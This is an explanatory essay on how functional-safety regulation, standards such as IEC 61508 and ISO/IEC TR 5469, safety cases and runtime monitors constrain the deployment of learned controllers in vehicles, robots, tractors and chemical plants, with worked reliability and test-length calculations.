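# How safety rules for physical machines could limit machine learning and the pace of AI progress

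## What are pre-deployment rules, and how do they reach machine learning?

A pre-deployment rule is a legal requirement that a company must meet before it sells a machine, switches it on or uses it in a given place. Such rules govern cars, aircraft, medical devices, industrial robots and the controllers of chemical plants, all of which can injure people when they go wrong. Most of the rules date from a time when engineers wrote out each instruction a machine would follow. In machine learning, a training program instead adjusts a model's internal numbers until the model gives good enough answers on example data, and nobody writes down the resulting behaviour. A part of a control system that gets its behaviour this way is called a learned component. The old rules apply to learned components whether or not the drafters anticipated them.

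Few rules of this kind apply to software that only produces text or pictures, so the company behind a chatbot can replace its model overnight. A manufacturer that uses the same model to control a robot arm may have to write a risk assessment (a list of the ways the arm could hurt someone and what the manufacturer has done about each), follow a technical standard, and have an outside assessor check the result.

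Later changes may need approval too. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, is driver-assistance software that the company trained on recorded driving. The driver stays responsible at all times. In November 2026, Afonso (2026) reported in *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%* that Tesla would reduce how far the software may exceed speed limits in Europe. Although this change would make cars drive more slowly, Tesla had submitted it, along with others, to the RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority, which approved it.

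### The legal forms

The RDW reviewed FSD under type approval, in which an authority approves a design before the maker may sell any unit of it. It examined the system for more than a year and a half, on a test track and on public roads, before approving it in April 2026. It also analysed data from vehicles driven in Europe and collected its own data, according to RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised*. The approval falls under a United Nations regulation for driver control assistance systems (Electrek, 2026). At first it applied only in the Netherlands, but other EU countries could recognise it individually. Use across the whole EU requires a vote of the member states, which could come in December 2026, according to *Tesla FSD in Europa* (Schröder, 2026). A careful company would have done some of the testing anyway, so not all of the year and a half counts as delay.

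In the United States, carmakers self-certify, which means they declare that their own products meet the rules, and the authority may check later. *Dutch authorities have officially approved Tesla's FSD self-driving tech* contrasts this with the European system and adds that American carmakers can then use their drivers to improve the software. A company that certifies itself must still follow the rules, but it doesn't have to wait for approval. Comparing Tesla's safety records on the two continents would not show which system works better, because cars in Europe run different versions of the software, according to an RDW statement in Global Times' *The Netherlands becomes 1st European country approving Tesla's self-driving system* (2026).

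Conformity assessment is the check that a product meets the law. For many products in the EU, the manufacturer does this check alone and then affixes the CE mark. For riskier products, the law requires third-party assessment by a notified body, an independent organisation authorised by a member state. Medical devices of class IIa and above need third-party assessment, for example, as the law firm Osborne Clarke notes in *Beyond Software* (2026). From January 2027, the new EU Machinery Regulation will extend the requirement to machines in which AI performs a safety function. A safety function is one whose failure could directly raise the risk of injury, such as an emergency stop or the detection of people.

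An operating permit covers what a company does in a particular place, whereas type approval covers a design. In California, makers of driverless cars hold permits to run them on the state's roads, and the state can add conditions while the cars are in use. The Legal 500's *California Enacts New Emergency Response Requirements For Autonomous Vehicle Manufacturers* (2026) describes the latest additions, in a law the governor signed in September 2026. From July 2028, the law will regulate where remote drivers work and how they get a licence, and will require companies to warn local governments when a whole fleet fails.

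California's rules for farm equipment assume a human operator but allow exemptions. A state workplace-safety rule, unchanged since 1977 according to Western Livestock Journal's *CA to revisit ban on driverless tractors*, requires self-propelled farm equipment in motion to "have an operator stationed at the vehicular controls". The Mendocino Voice (2026) explains that the operator may ride outside the driver's seat, but only within 10 feet of the controls and when the equipment is moving at no more than 2 miles per hour. A driverless tractor fails the requirement however safely it drives, because the rule requires a person to be present. Agri-Pulse reported that Cal/OSHA, the state's workplace-safety agency, accepts driverless machines only when no workers are in the danger zone, which in effect means empty fields.

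To deploy a machine that does not meet a rule, a company needs an exemption, which usually limits how many machines it can deploy, for how long, or where. Monarch Tractor, which made a tractor that can run with or without a driver, had an exemption called a temporary experimental variance.

### How a voluntary standard comes to bind

Much of the technical detail is in standards rather than in the law itself. Committees of companies, researchers and other interested parties agree on these standards, and following them is voluntary. *AI at work* (Becker, Junginger and colleagues, 2021), a study of standards for AI in German and European workplaces, describes how legislators nevertheless give them legal effect. Under EU law, a harmonised standard is one listed in the Union's Official Journal as a specification of a particular law. A manufacturer who applies it in full gets a presumption of conformity,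 which means authorities assume that the product meets the legal requirements the standard covers. The list for the EU's older Machinery Directive had 529 entries. A manufacturer may ignore them all, but must then show with its own evidence that the machine meets the law.

When no harmonised standard fits, companies often fall back on IEC 61508, the basic international standard for functional safety. Functional safety is the engineering discipline of showing that safety functions work when needed, including when parts fail. When Becker and colleagues wrote, IEC 61508 did not deal with the particular features of AI systems. A company that wanted to use a learned component to detect people could therefore have no settled text to follow, even if no rule prohibited the component.

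Regulators sometimes write a standard into a rule. Mondaq's *Practical Implications Of California's Proposed Revisions To Emergency Medical Services* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the California board that sets workplace-safety rules approved new requirements for first-aid kits. An employer can buy a kit that meets a national voluntary standard or have a physician or other licensed health professional decide the contents, according to Seyfarth's *California Finally Modernizes First Aid Requirements*. Most employers will presumably buy the kit because that is the easier way to comply, although the standard remains voluntary.

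Customers also press companies to meet safety standards. Carole Franklin, who directs standards development at the American automation trade association A3, told a conference on humanoid robots that standards are not law but that the market makes companies comply in practice. According to ZDNet Korea, she said a company has to comply once a customer or a regulator demands certification. The company may have to wait if the relevant standard doesn't exist yet. Work on an international safety standard for robots that fall over when they lose power, which includes most two-legged ones, was formally approved in May 2025, and the standard should be published around May 2028, a schedule Franklin called fast for standards work.

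Liability law gives manufacturers a further reason to comply. German product-safety and liability law uses terms such as "state of the art", and Becker and colleagues note that following the relevant standards counts in a manufacturer's favour in liability disputes. An insurer that covers the manufacturer against such claims has reason to ask about the same standards before it sets a premium. This is an inference from who pays the claims, and it doesn't show how often insurers insist on compliance.

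### Control before and after deployment

Type approval, outside assessment and permits hold a machine back until someone approves it. Authorities and courts can also act once it is in use. Inspectors can check products already on the market, and a recall obliges the maker to repair or take back units it has sold. In July 2026 the American road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, wrote to developers of driverless cars about what it called "a clear pattern" of cars already in service interfering with police and other first responders. According to The Legal 500, the agency told developers to prioritize fixing this and said it would keep using its enforcement powers against those who did not deal with significant safety problems.

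Liability applies later still, after someone has been harmed. EU member states have until 9 December 2026 to write a new Product Liability Directive into national law. The directive covers software, including AI, and an injured person does not have to prove that the manufacturer was negligent. According to Osborne Clarke, once the claimant presents enough evidence to make a defect plausible, the manufacturer must disclose the relevant evidence it holds. If it refuses, the court may presume the product was defective. A product that breaches EU safety law counts as defective, so a company that skips a pre-deployment requirement also weakens its position in any later lawsuit. Courts will also consider a product's ability to keep learning after sale.

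The timing of control matters a good deal for machine learning because much of the evidence about a learned component comes from using it. Control after deployment lets that evidence build up, but some people may get hurt in the meantime. Imposing control before deployment avoids that risk but can also cut off the evidence.

California's tractor rule has come close to doing so. The Mendocino Voice traces the history. Cal/OSHA answered a first petition to change the rule, in 2019, by citing a "dearth of empirical study" on autonomous equipment, and the state's standards board rejected the petition. Monarch petitioned in December 2021, but the board refused again and told its staff to follow Monarch's experimental variance. In November 2025 Monarch gave notice that it was laying off 97 workers. Michael Miiller, who represented winegrape growers on the state's advisory committee, said that labour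 unions wanted data from Californian farms and that existing law prevents anyone from collecting it. By the end of August 2026 the board had not opened a rulemaking.

Miiller speaks for one side, and two worker organisations on the committee did not answer the newspaper's questions about his account. Experiments can still be run lawfully under a variance. But the board had made its evidence depend on a single company's trial, and that company has since laid off its workforce.

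### Restriction by accident and by design

The regulators who wrote the tractor rule wanted to prevent rollovers and stop workers from jumping off moving machines, both of which had killed and injured people, according to Agri-Pulse. They were not thinking about automation. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy thinks such unintended effects on automation are common. In a Federal Register notice (2025), it argued that most federal rules predate modern AI and rest on assumptions about human-operated systems. Regulators assumed, for instance, that a person could explain each decision, someone would supervise the work, and a product would stay the same after testing.

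The notice sorts these barriers by what it would take to remove them. If an old requirement fits AI badly, an agency can often use a waiver, a pilot programme or an exemption. If a statute is written for human decision-makers and allows no flexibility, only new legislation or a thorough rewriting of the rules will help. Unclear rules need guidance. Other barriers arise within agencies, which may not know they have the power to grant an exception. Rules that target AI directly form a separate category.

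The EU's AI Act belongs in that last category, though it relies on older law. As Osborne Clarke described the Act in May 2026, an AI system that serves as a safety component counts as high-risk if the product containing it already needs third-party assessment under one of the listed product-safety laws. A class IIa medical device with such a component is therefore subject to the Act's duties for high-risk AI because of its classification under medical-device law.

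The Electronic Privacy Information Center, an American advocacy group, objected to the whole exercise. Its *Comments from the Electronic Privacy Information Center* rejected the idea that existing laws hinder AI, and described them as a necessary protection for the people whom AI affects. The objection has some force even when a rule restricts machine learning by accident. A farm worker beside a driverless tractor faces the same risk whatever the rule's drafters had in mind in the 1970s. The California board has also now considered driverless tractors twice and kept the rule, so the restriction is now deliberate. Knowing how a rule came to block machine learning helps in working out who could change it, but whether they should depends on the risk.

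### Bits, atoms and three speeds

People often describe the difference between the chatbot and the robot arm as one between the "world of bits" and the "world of atoms". Nicholas Negroponte, who co-founded the MIT Media Lab, was using both phrases by 1995. In a *Wired* interview preserved in Elon University's database of early internet predictions, he compared the prospects for privacy in the two worlds. In his book *Being Digital*, which the university also excerpts, he made the logistical point that distributing atoms is far more complex than moving bits and takes an enormous company.

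The investor Peter Thiel used the phrases to make a claim about regulation. Fortune (2014) reported that from about 2008 he argued that advances in computing had hidden disappointing progress in energy, transport and biotechnology, and that this slowdown explained why American incomes had barely grown since 1973. In *Peter Thiel on Stagnation, Innovation, and What Not To Name Your Company*, the first episode of Conversations with Tyler, he blamed the slowdown on regulation, saying that "bits were unregulated and atoms were regulated". He said that starting a software company cost perhaps $100,000, while getting a new drug through the American regulator cost perhaps $1 billion.

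These are round numbers from a live conversation, and they compare founding a company with finishing a product. Thiel called the stagnation overdetermined and also blamed discouragement, since talented people stop entering a field with a record of failure. He saw self-driving cars, which he placed at the boundary of bits and atoms, as a natural place for progress to resume, though with some regulatory difficulty.

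He argues that regulation slows technology and that slower technology slows income growth. Each step needs its own evidence, as it would in a similar argument about AI. For AI, it helps to distinguish three speeds. Use in machines is how fast machine learning enters the vehicles, robots and devices that people buy and operate. Economic growth is how fast AI raises total output. Frontier capability is what the most capable AI models can do, whether or not they are widely used, and its speed is how fast the best models improve.

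A rule can slow one of these and barely affect the others. California's operator requirement keeps driverless tractors away from farm workers, so it slows the use of machine learning in machines. How much it slows economic growth depends on how much labour such tractors would save and on farming's share of the economy. It could affect frontier capability only indirectly, for instance if AI developers needed data from working tractors to train better models, or needed income from tractor software to pay for training.

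## Why is a learned controller hard to certify?

Most rules for machines, unlike California's tractor rule, let a manufacturer use any technology, provided it can show that the machine's safety functions work. This is hard to show for learned components, because the accepted methods assume that somebody specified the software's behaviour before building it.

### How engineers show that a safety function works

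The designers of a robot arm that stacks boxes in a warehouse begin by listing the ways it could hurt someone. They then deal with each hazard in a fixed order, which *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (Adler and Klaes, 2022) describes for European machinery. They first try to remove the hazard, for example by fitting a weaker motor. If that would make the arm useless, they add a protective device, such as a light barrier that shuts the arm down when someone crosses the beam. Warnings to the user come last. Functional safety deals with whether the protective device will work when someone needs it.

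The designers then work out how reliable the device has to be. Suppose the unprotected arm would seriously injure someone about once in ten years, and the tolerable rate is once in 5,000 years. The device has to cut the risk by a factor of 500, so it may fail at most once in every 500 times it is needed. IEC 61508, the basic functional-safety standard, sorts such requirements into four safety integrity levels, or SILs. It has one scale for functions needed no more than once a year and another for functions needed more often or all the time.

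| Level | Needed rarely: chance of failing on each demand | Needed often or continuously: dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

One failure in 500 falls within SIL 2. That allowance covers the whole chain, which engineers usually divide into a sensor, a logic unit that decides, and a final element such as a brake, according to slides from the Norwegian university NTNU for an industry event (2024). A learned component that does only the sensing therefore gets just part of the allowance.

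An engineer can estimate a relay's failure rate because relays wear out at random. Software doesn't wear out, but if it contains a mistake, it fails every time the same conditions recur. Engineers call this a systematic failure, and Adler and Klaes point out that the standards apply their numerical targets only to random hardware faults. For software, IEC 61508 instead has tables of recommended techniques, which become more demanding as the SIL rises.

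Many of these techniques depend on traceability. Engineers link each hazard to a written requirement, each requirement to a part of the design, each part of the design to specific lines of code, and those lines to a test. An assessor can then start from any line and find out why it is there, or from any hazard and find the code that deals with it. Verification checks each stage against the one before. Reviewers read the code, and testers run it until they have exercised every statement or every branch.

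Nobody has quantified how well these techniques work. Adler and Klaes treat this as one of the main obstacles to extending the system to machine learning. It would be reasonable to accept a new technique for neural networks if it worked as well as the old ones do for ordinary code, but the standards don't state how well those work.

### What a neural network breaks

A neural network is a common kind of learned component whose parameters are the numbers that training adjusts. In 2024 the two main international standards bodies, ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), published ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report on using AI systems in safety functions. India reissued the text unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). The report describes how the usual chain of evidence fails for AI systems.

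The first difficulty is the lack of a written specification. For a network that detects people, the training pictures and the measure of error take the place of a written description of what the network should do. A requirement to detect all pedestrians leaves open whether the pictures should include a person in a wheelchair. Requirements can sometimes be made more precise. TR 5469 mentions sensor standards that break person detection down into things an engineer can check, such as how many pixels or measurement samples must return a value within a set tolerance. Those requirements apply whatever technology does the detecting.

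A learned controller also lacks traceability. In ordinary software, an engineer can add a protection against one hazard and test it separately. But if a developer adds pictures of wheelchairs to a network's training data, retraining may also change how the network responds to cyclists. Morikawa and Matsubara (2020), in *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components*, conclude that developers have to revalidate the whole system after any retraining, which makes updates expensive.

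Reviewers can't tell how a trained network will behave by reading its code line by line, because the code is mostly general-purpose arithmetic and the behaviour comes from the parameters. Testing every branch doesn't help much either. The network performs nearly the same sequence of multiplications for every picture, so a handful of pictures could run almost all the code and still leave almost all the behaviour untested. Proving mathematically that a deep network's outputs are correct is an NP-hard problem, according to *Practical Solutions for Machine Learning Safety in Autonomous Vehicles* (Mohseni, Pitale and colleagues, 2020). This means that no known method stays fast on the hardest cases as networks grow.

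Many established software-safety methods still apply to learned controllers, and the difficulty is concentrated in the trained model. Mohseni and colleagues cite an analysis of the software methods in ISO 26262, the functional-safety standard for cars, which found that about 40% of them do not apply to machine-learning models. The rest presumably do, at least in part. Under TR 5469, the software libraries that run a network count as ordinary code, which a manufacturer can certify in the usual way.

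A learned controller is hardest to certify for situations unlike its training data. *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence* (Braband and Schäbe, 2020) explains why by comparing a neural network with a straight line fitted to points on a graph. It uses four small data sets, constructed by the statistician Francis Anscombe in 1973, that all give the same line and the same summary statistics to two decimal places. On a graph, the first set is scattered fairly evenly around the line, the second forms a smooth curve, and the third forms a straight line with one stray point. In the fourth, a single distant point determines the slope. Someone who saw only the statistics would trust all four lines equally. A network's score on its test images is a similar statistic, but nobody can plot the network's data on paper to see what has gone wrong.

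The data can also change after training, for example with the seasons or when a technician replaces a sensor with a slightly different model. Ordinary software might report an error when an input is outside its range, but a network usually returns an answer, and its confidence score may be high even when the answer is wrong. TR 5469 also describes deliberate attacks in which stickers on an object change how a network classifies it.

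Error rates are also a problem. In 2022 Adler and Klaes put the error rate of trained models on common classification tasks at between 1 in 10 and 1 in 1,000, while SIL 4 allows a safety function to fail on no more than 1 demand in 10,000. The comparison is rough, because the models were not safety sensors, later models may do better, and a robot that misses a person in one video frame may detect them in the next. But the gap is too wide for a developer to close just by documenting the training more carefully.

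### Where the standards stand in late 2026

The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 lists "Artificial intelligence – fault correction" in a table of techniques for designing software (Table A.2 of Part 3). Becker and colleagues report that the standard makes no recommendation for or against the technique at SIL 1. At SIL 2, 3 and 4, it marks the technique NR, for "not recommended". A manufacturer may still use the technique if it justifies the choice and the assessor agrees.

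The entry also covers less than people often suppose. Part 7 of the standard says that AI may help predict and correct faults and support maintenance. Braband and Schäbe conclude that the drafters meant a system that responds to a fault by altering the controller, which would make the controller unpredictable. A network that steers a vehicle or detects a person isn't correcting a fault. The next entry in the table, dynamic reconfiguration, is also marked NR at SIL 2 to 4. Morikawa and Matsubara read the two entries more broadly and count repeated learning as a form of reconfiguration.

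The narrower reading fits the text better, at least for a network whose parameters stay fixed after training. But it doesn't help a manufacturer much, because even if the AI entry doesn't apply, the standard's other software requirements do, and those assume a specification and readable code.

TR 5469 grades AI technology by how well existing methods can deal with it. In Class I, a developer can use existing standards. In Class II, those standards fall short but extra methods can make up the difference, and in Class III no known methods are sufficient. TR 5469 also grades how the technology is used. At Usage Level A1, the AI can make decisions within a safety function. At Level D, it has no effect on any safety function because the designers have isolated it. Existing standards allow all three classes at Level D, but Class III technology has no accepted route at any other level. Deep-learning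 models are expected to fall mostly into Class II or III, so an assessor's choice between the two can determine whether a model has an accepted route outside Level D.

TR 5469 is a technical report and contains no requirements, so a company cannot certify a product to it. ISO and IEC are turning the material into a three-part technical specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440. According to *Artificial intelligence*, a project page from the German standards body DIN, Part 1 will contain requirements for using AI inside safety functions, using conventional safety functions to guard an AI system, and using AI to develop safety functions. The catalogue entry for ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* lists 11 April 2026 as the end of the comment period on a committee draft of Part 3, which gives examples. Manufacturers designing machines in late 2026 have therefore probably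 had to work from drafts.

IEC 61508 is also close to a new edition. Between February and May 2025, national committees voted on a draft of the software part, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025). IEC registered the final draft on 1 June 2026, and the next stage is due on 24 August. *Standards Development*, a page by the 61508 Association, an industry group that nominates members to the British committee, gives early 2027 as the publication date, when the old edition will be more than 16 years old. According to IEC, the scope of a draft of the new Part 1 refers to "software technology class I, II or III". The wording matches the classes in TR 5469, so the new edition will probably sort learned components in a similar way. How strict the new edition is on those components will depend on the requirements for each class.

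Some industries are addressing AI in their own standards. Carmakers have had a specification since December 2024, ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024). Railway engineers are more cautious. The working group on their software standard plans an amendment that acknowledges AI's potential in areas that are not safety-critical, according to iTeh Standards' *Railway Applications*.

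New documents may not settle how engineers can verify and validate machine-learning subsystems in safety-critical uses. *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems* (Ladkin, 2024), a commentary on TR 5469, called this an "open question".

### How much testing would be enough?

A manufacturer could try to avoid the problem by testing the machine without analyzing how the network works inside. It would run the machine for a long time, count the dangerous failures, and show that the rate is low enough.

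The length of the test follows from a short calculation. Suppose dangerous failures occur independently, at a constant average rate of λ per hour. The chance of seeing none in t hours is then

P(no failures) = e^(−λt).

Let λ be the highest rate the rules allow. The test should be long enough that a machine with this rate would probably have failed at least once. If the assessor wants confidence C, a machine at the limit should get through the test without a failure with probability no greater than 1 − C. Setting e^(−λt) equal to 1 − C and solving for t gives

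t = −ln(1 − C) / λ.

At 95% confidence, −ln(0.05) is 2.996, so the test takes about 3/λ hours.

SIL 2 allows a function in continuous use at most one dangerous failure per million hours, so the test would take 3 million hours. One machine would need about 342 years. A thousand machines running day and night would need four months, which a large company could manage. SIL 3 requires ten times as many hours and SIL 4 a hundred times as many, so at SIL 4 the same thousand machines would need 34 years. A single dangerous failure during the test raises the required hours from 3/λ to about 4.7/λ.

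Braband and Schäbe give the same figure for SIL 4, 300 million failure-free hours, and say that experience shows how hard it is to collect so many. (For SIL 1 they give 3 million hours, ten times what the formula requires, which may be a misprint.)

The best-known use of this reasoning is *Driving to Safety* (2016), a report by Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. They asked how far driverless cars would have to drive to show that they kill people no more often than human drivers do. American drivers were involved in 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. The formula works for miles as well as hours. Dividing 2.996 by 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ deaths per mile gives 275 million miles without a death, which matches the report's figure. Kalra and Paddock imagined a fleet of 100 cars driving around the clock at an average of 25 miles per hour, which would cover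 21.9 million miles a year and need 12.5 years to drive that far.

Estimating the death rate to within 20%, at 95% confidence, would take far more driving. The fleet would have to record about 96 deaths, because the margin of error is roughly 1.96 divided by the square root of the number of deaths. At the human rate, that would take 8.8 billion miles, which again agrees with the report, or about 400 years for the same fleet. Tests based on injuries or crashes need much less driving because both are much more common than deaths. People have 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so 3.9 million miles without an injury would show, at 95% confidence, that the fleet's injury rate is lower. The fleet would cover that distance in about two months.

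These figures depend on several assumptions, some of them optimistic. The test must resemble later use, and a million hours without a dangerous failure in one warehouse are weak evidence of safety in a busier one. The software must stay the same throughout the test, although a developer who learns something from it will want to retrain. Observers must also notice every dangerous failure, including those that hurt nobody.

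The calculation also ignores anything known before the test, which increases the amount of testing needed. Engineers can save time by testing rare and dangerous situations more often than they occur in real life, as TR 5469 suggests, or by simulating them, though they then have to show that the simulator is realistic enough. Much less testing is needed for functions that a machine rarely uses. Showing fewer than one failure in 10,000 demands takes about 30,000 independent demands without a failure. Consecutive frames of the same worker are not independent, so 30,000 of them amount to far fewer than 30,000 independent demands. And if the network makes one error in every thousand pictures, a fair test will show that it doesn't meet the requirement.

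Analysing the model could in principle replace much of the testing. Braband and Schäbe give a toy example in which a system sorts objects into "left" and "right" by measuring a single quantity. They assume that the measurements in each group follow a known bell curve, so the error rate can be calculated. If the centres of the groups are ten standard deviations apart and the dividing line is halfway between them, the system misplaces about 3 objects in 10 million. This result depends entirely on the far tails of the curves, where there are hardly any data. Braband and Schäbe call the example academic because it assumes that the true model is known, which is not the case for a network that processes camera images.

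### Safety cases

If neither the tables of techniques nor testing alone can show that a machine is safe enough, the manufacturer can make a safety case for that particular machine. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Adler and Klaes propose using safety cases in place of the fixed link between a SIL and a list of techniques.

The argument starts with a claim, for example that a driverless warehouse truck will not hit a worker. The manufacturer divides this into smaller claims that together would make it true, such as that the detector reports any worker in the truck's path early enough and that the brakes stop the truck within a certain distance. It keeps dividing until evidence, such as brake measurements or detector test results, can support each claim directly. It also records its assumptions at each step. Adler and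 Klaes give the example of an infrared camera, which can find workers only if their body heat is detectable through their clothes. The manufacturer may then have to restrict what people wear on the site. If the camera comes from a supplier, the supplier can provide its own safety case, and the manufacturer checks that each assumption in one case matches a guarantee in the other.

Adler and Klaes have a good reason for wanting the safety argument in writing. A list of techniques also rests on an argument, but the people who drafted the standard left it unwritten. The drafters assumed that safety functions would be fairly simple. When a function has to interpret a scene as complex as a crowded yard, an auditor can tick every item on the list without learning whether the machine is safe.

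A safety case can be tidy and still wrong. The manufacturer writes it and wants it to succeed, and no table sets how much evidence is enough. Braband and Schäbe note that the 2019 draft of UL 4600, an American standard that requires a safety case for autonomous vehicles, covers what a company must argue but not how. Its preface warns that conformance "is not a guarantee of a safe automated vehicle". A safety case also doesn't make the detector more accurate, so if the detector misses one worker in a thousand, the case has to account for that miss rate.

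Adler and Klaes can answer the point about accuracy, because a safety case lets designers reduce what they need from the detector. The designers can slow the truck down, keep visitors out of the aisle or add a second sensor, and then show that a weaker detector is good enough in that setting. A general target for every SIL 3 function would give them no credit for this. As for the manufacturer's bias, an outside assessor can at least challenge the weakest step of a written argument, which is difficult with an unwritten one.

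That reply doesn't help a company that wants to know in advance what will pass. A company can use a table of techniques to plan the work before it builds anything, but with a safety case it may discover only at the end that the assessor wants more evidence, when another assessor might have been satisfied. For a novel machine, this uncertainty could cause as much delay as a strict rule. The uncertainty should shrink as assessors see more cases and agree more on what they expect.

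### Runtime monitors

A runtime monitor is a simpler, conventionally verified system that takes over the safety function from the learned component. The network still controls what the machine does, but the monitor checks it continuously and overrides it when it leaves safe limits. Morikawa and Matsubara describe runtime monitoring as one of the most popular measures in functional safety.

The designers first define the limits, for instance a minimum distance between a mobile robot and the nearest person. They then build a monitor that measures the distance with its own sensor and stops the robot before it gets too close. The monitor has to meet the SIL that the hazard analysis assigned to the learned controller. The designers must also show that the monitor is independent of the controller, so that a crash in the controller's computer or the failure of a shared power supply cannot disable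 the monitor. If they succeed, they can treat the controller as having no safety role, and nobody has to certify it. Industrial plants use a separate safety system in much the same way.

The time a robot takes to stop complicates the limits. Suppose the robot moves at 2 metres per second, brakes at 2 metres per second squared and needs 0.2 seconds to react. It travels 0.4 metres before the brakes act and 1 metre while braking. The whole stop takes 1.2 seconds, during which a person walking towards the robot at 1.6 metres per second covers another 1.9 metres. The monitor therefore has to act when the person is still 3.3 metres away. For more complicated systems, engineers can find such boundaries with mathematical tools called barrier functions, which identify a set of states from which the machine can always stay safe, whatever the learned component does next within stated limits.

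The main objection to monitors is that their boundaries tend to be conservative. The robot in the example stops for anyone within 3.3 metres, even someone walking away. TR 5469 warns that simple limits can restrict a learned component so much that it just imitates the limiter, which removes the benefit of using machine learning. Adler and Klaes also point out that a shutdown can be dangerous in some situations.

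Designers can recover some of the lost performance by having the monitor slow the robot before stopping it. Slowing the same robot to half a metre per second reduces the distance at which it must stop to about 0.9 metres, so it can keep working near people, though slowly. This is a fair compromise for many machines, and it explains why a company can sell a robot with an uncertified network inside it today.

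The compromise fails when recognising the danger is the hard part. A laser scanner can measure the distance to an object without identifying it, but it can't judge whether a patient is about to fall or a pedestrian means to cross the road. If only a network can make that judgement, a simple monitor has nothing to check it against. Mohseni and colleagues point out that monitors in ordinary software follow rules to catch problems such as a crash or a faulty signal, whereas predicting when a network will misread an image is a different sort of task. One method they describe estimates the network's uncertainty by running it many times with small random changes. An implementation for a steering network needed 128 runs, which is slow for a moving car. Other methods train a second network to predict the first one's errors, but the second network then has to be certified too.

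A manufacturer could also have several networks vote. If each of three networks errs once in a thousand pictures, and their errors are independent, two or more will be wrong on the same picture only about 3 times in a million. Morikawa and Matsubara propose having different teams build the networks from different data to make shared errors less likely. But if all three share 5% of their errors, perhaps because none was trained on pictures of a person lying on the floor, the shared errors alone occur 50 times in a million. There is some reason to expect shared errors, since TR 5469 notes that images designed to fool one network often fool others with a different structure. A manufacturer that relies on voting therefore has to show how rarely the networks fail together. Unless it has some other argument that their errors are independent, it must again count failure-free hours.

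## Where may machine learning sit in an industrial control system?

Chemical companies installed separate safety systems long before anyone trained a neural network to control a valve. Such a system works as a runtime monitor, so a plant owner can use a learned controller without certifying it.

### The layers around a reactor

In some chemical reactors, the reaction gives off heat and cooling water carries it away. If the cooling fails, the chemicals get hotter, react faster and give off still more heat, and the pressure may eventually burst the vessel. The owner guards against this with layers of protection, each of which should work even if the ones before it have failed. Honeywell (2017) reproduces a diagram of these layers from IEC 61511, the functional-safety standard for process industries such as chemicals, oil and gas. The table applies these layers to such a reactor, with made-up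 temperatures.

| Layer | What it does at the reactor | Place for machine learning |
|---|---|---|
| Process design | Keeps the vessel strong and the quantity of chemicals small | None while the plant runs |
| Basic control | Reads a temperature sensor and adjusts the cooling water to hold 150 °C | Setting the target or moving the valve |
| Alarms and operator | At 160 °C an alarm sounds and the operator cuts the feed | Early warnings and advice |
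| Shutdown system | At 170 °C closes the feed valve, using its own sensor and computer | Almost none |
| Relief valve | Opens when the pressure overcomes a spring | None, as it has no software |
| Emergency response | Firefighting and evacuation | Outside the control system |

The shutdown system, which engineers call a safety instrumented system, is the main subject of IEC 61511. The European edition, CENELEC's *Functional safety* (2017), covers the system's hardware and application programming. In a drawing by NTNU, the shutdown logic for a pressure vessel is a single if-then rule that connects a pressure measurement to a valve. An engineer can trace such a rule to the hazard it addresses and test it thoroughly, so a learned component would add little.

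### Why independence makes room for learning

Suppose the basic control system loses control of the reactor once in 10 years. The shutdown system fails on 1 demand in 200, and the relief valve on 1 in 100. To be cautious, the engineer gives the operator no credit. If the failures are independent, the vessel bursts at a rate of

0.1 × 0.005 × 0.01 = 0.000005 per year,

or once in 200,000 years. The calculation includes how often the basic controller loses control, but nothing about how it works. Nobody has to trace its code to a specification. IEC 61511 also prevents owners from relying on it too heavily. For an ordinary basic control system, they may not assume a dangerous failure rate better than 1 in 100,000 hours, which is about once in 11 years.

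A learned controller can still make the plant more dangerous. If it loses control once a year, the vessel bursts once in 20,000 years. An owner whose limit is once in 100,000 years would then need a shutdown system that fails on no more than 1 demand in 1,000. The owner therefore needs a rough estimate of how often the learned controller will lose control. That is much easier to get than proof that it almost never will.

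The multiplication is valid only if the layers fail independently. Suppose the controller and the shutdown system share a temperature sensor that sticks at a low reading once in 50 years. The controller turns down the cooling because the reactor seems too cold, and the shutdown system doesn't react. Only the relief valve is left, so this fault alone bursts the vessel once in 5,000 years, 40 times as often as in the original calculation. The first edition of the standard, published by IEC (2003), has a separate clause on preventing such common-cause failures.

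Owners used to keep the control and shutdown systems physically separate and unconnected. The 61508 Association (2023) reports that integrated systems are increasingly common, though designs that combine control and shutdown more fully are still rare. In integrated designs, engineers preserve independence by other means, such as separate processors and different software. An owner who adds a learned controller to an integrated plant should check that it cannot change the shutdown settings.

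Keeping machine learning out of the shutdown system also helps keep that system independent of the controller. If developers trained both on records from the same plant, an unusual mixture of chemicals might cause both to fail at once, just when the shutdown system was needed. Developers would also need evidence for the shutdown system's failure rate of 1 in 200, and learned safety functions are difficult to specify and test.

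The standards offer little help with that evidence. Sovrano and Masetti (2022), in *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act*, describe the process-industry standard as being as rigid on AI as IEC 61508. *Locks for the use of IEC 61508 to ML Safety-Critical Applications* also calls IEC 61508 unsuitable for certifying complex learned algorithms. This would matter most for hazards that simple sensors miss, such as a leak that only a camera can see, and less for an overheating reactor, where a thermometer is enough.

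### Advice and targets

Yokogawa (2022), a Japanese maker of control systems, distinguishes three roles for AI in running a plant. The AI can suggest settings to an operator, enter target values for the existing controls, or move the valves itself.

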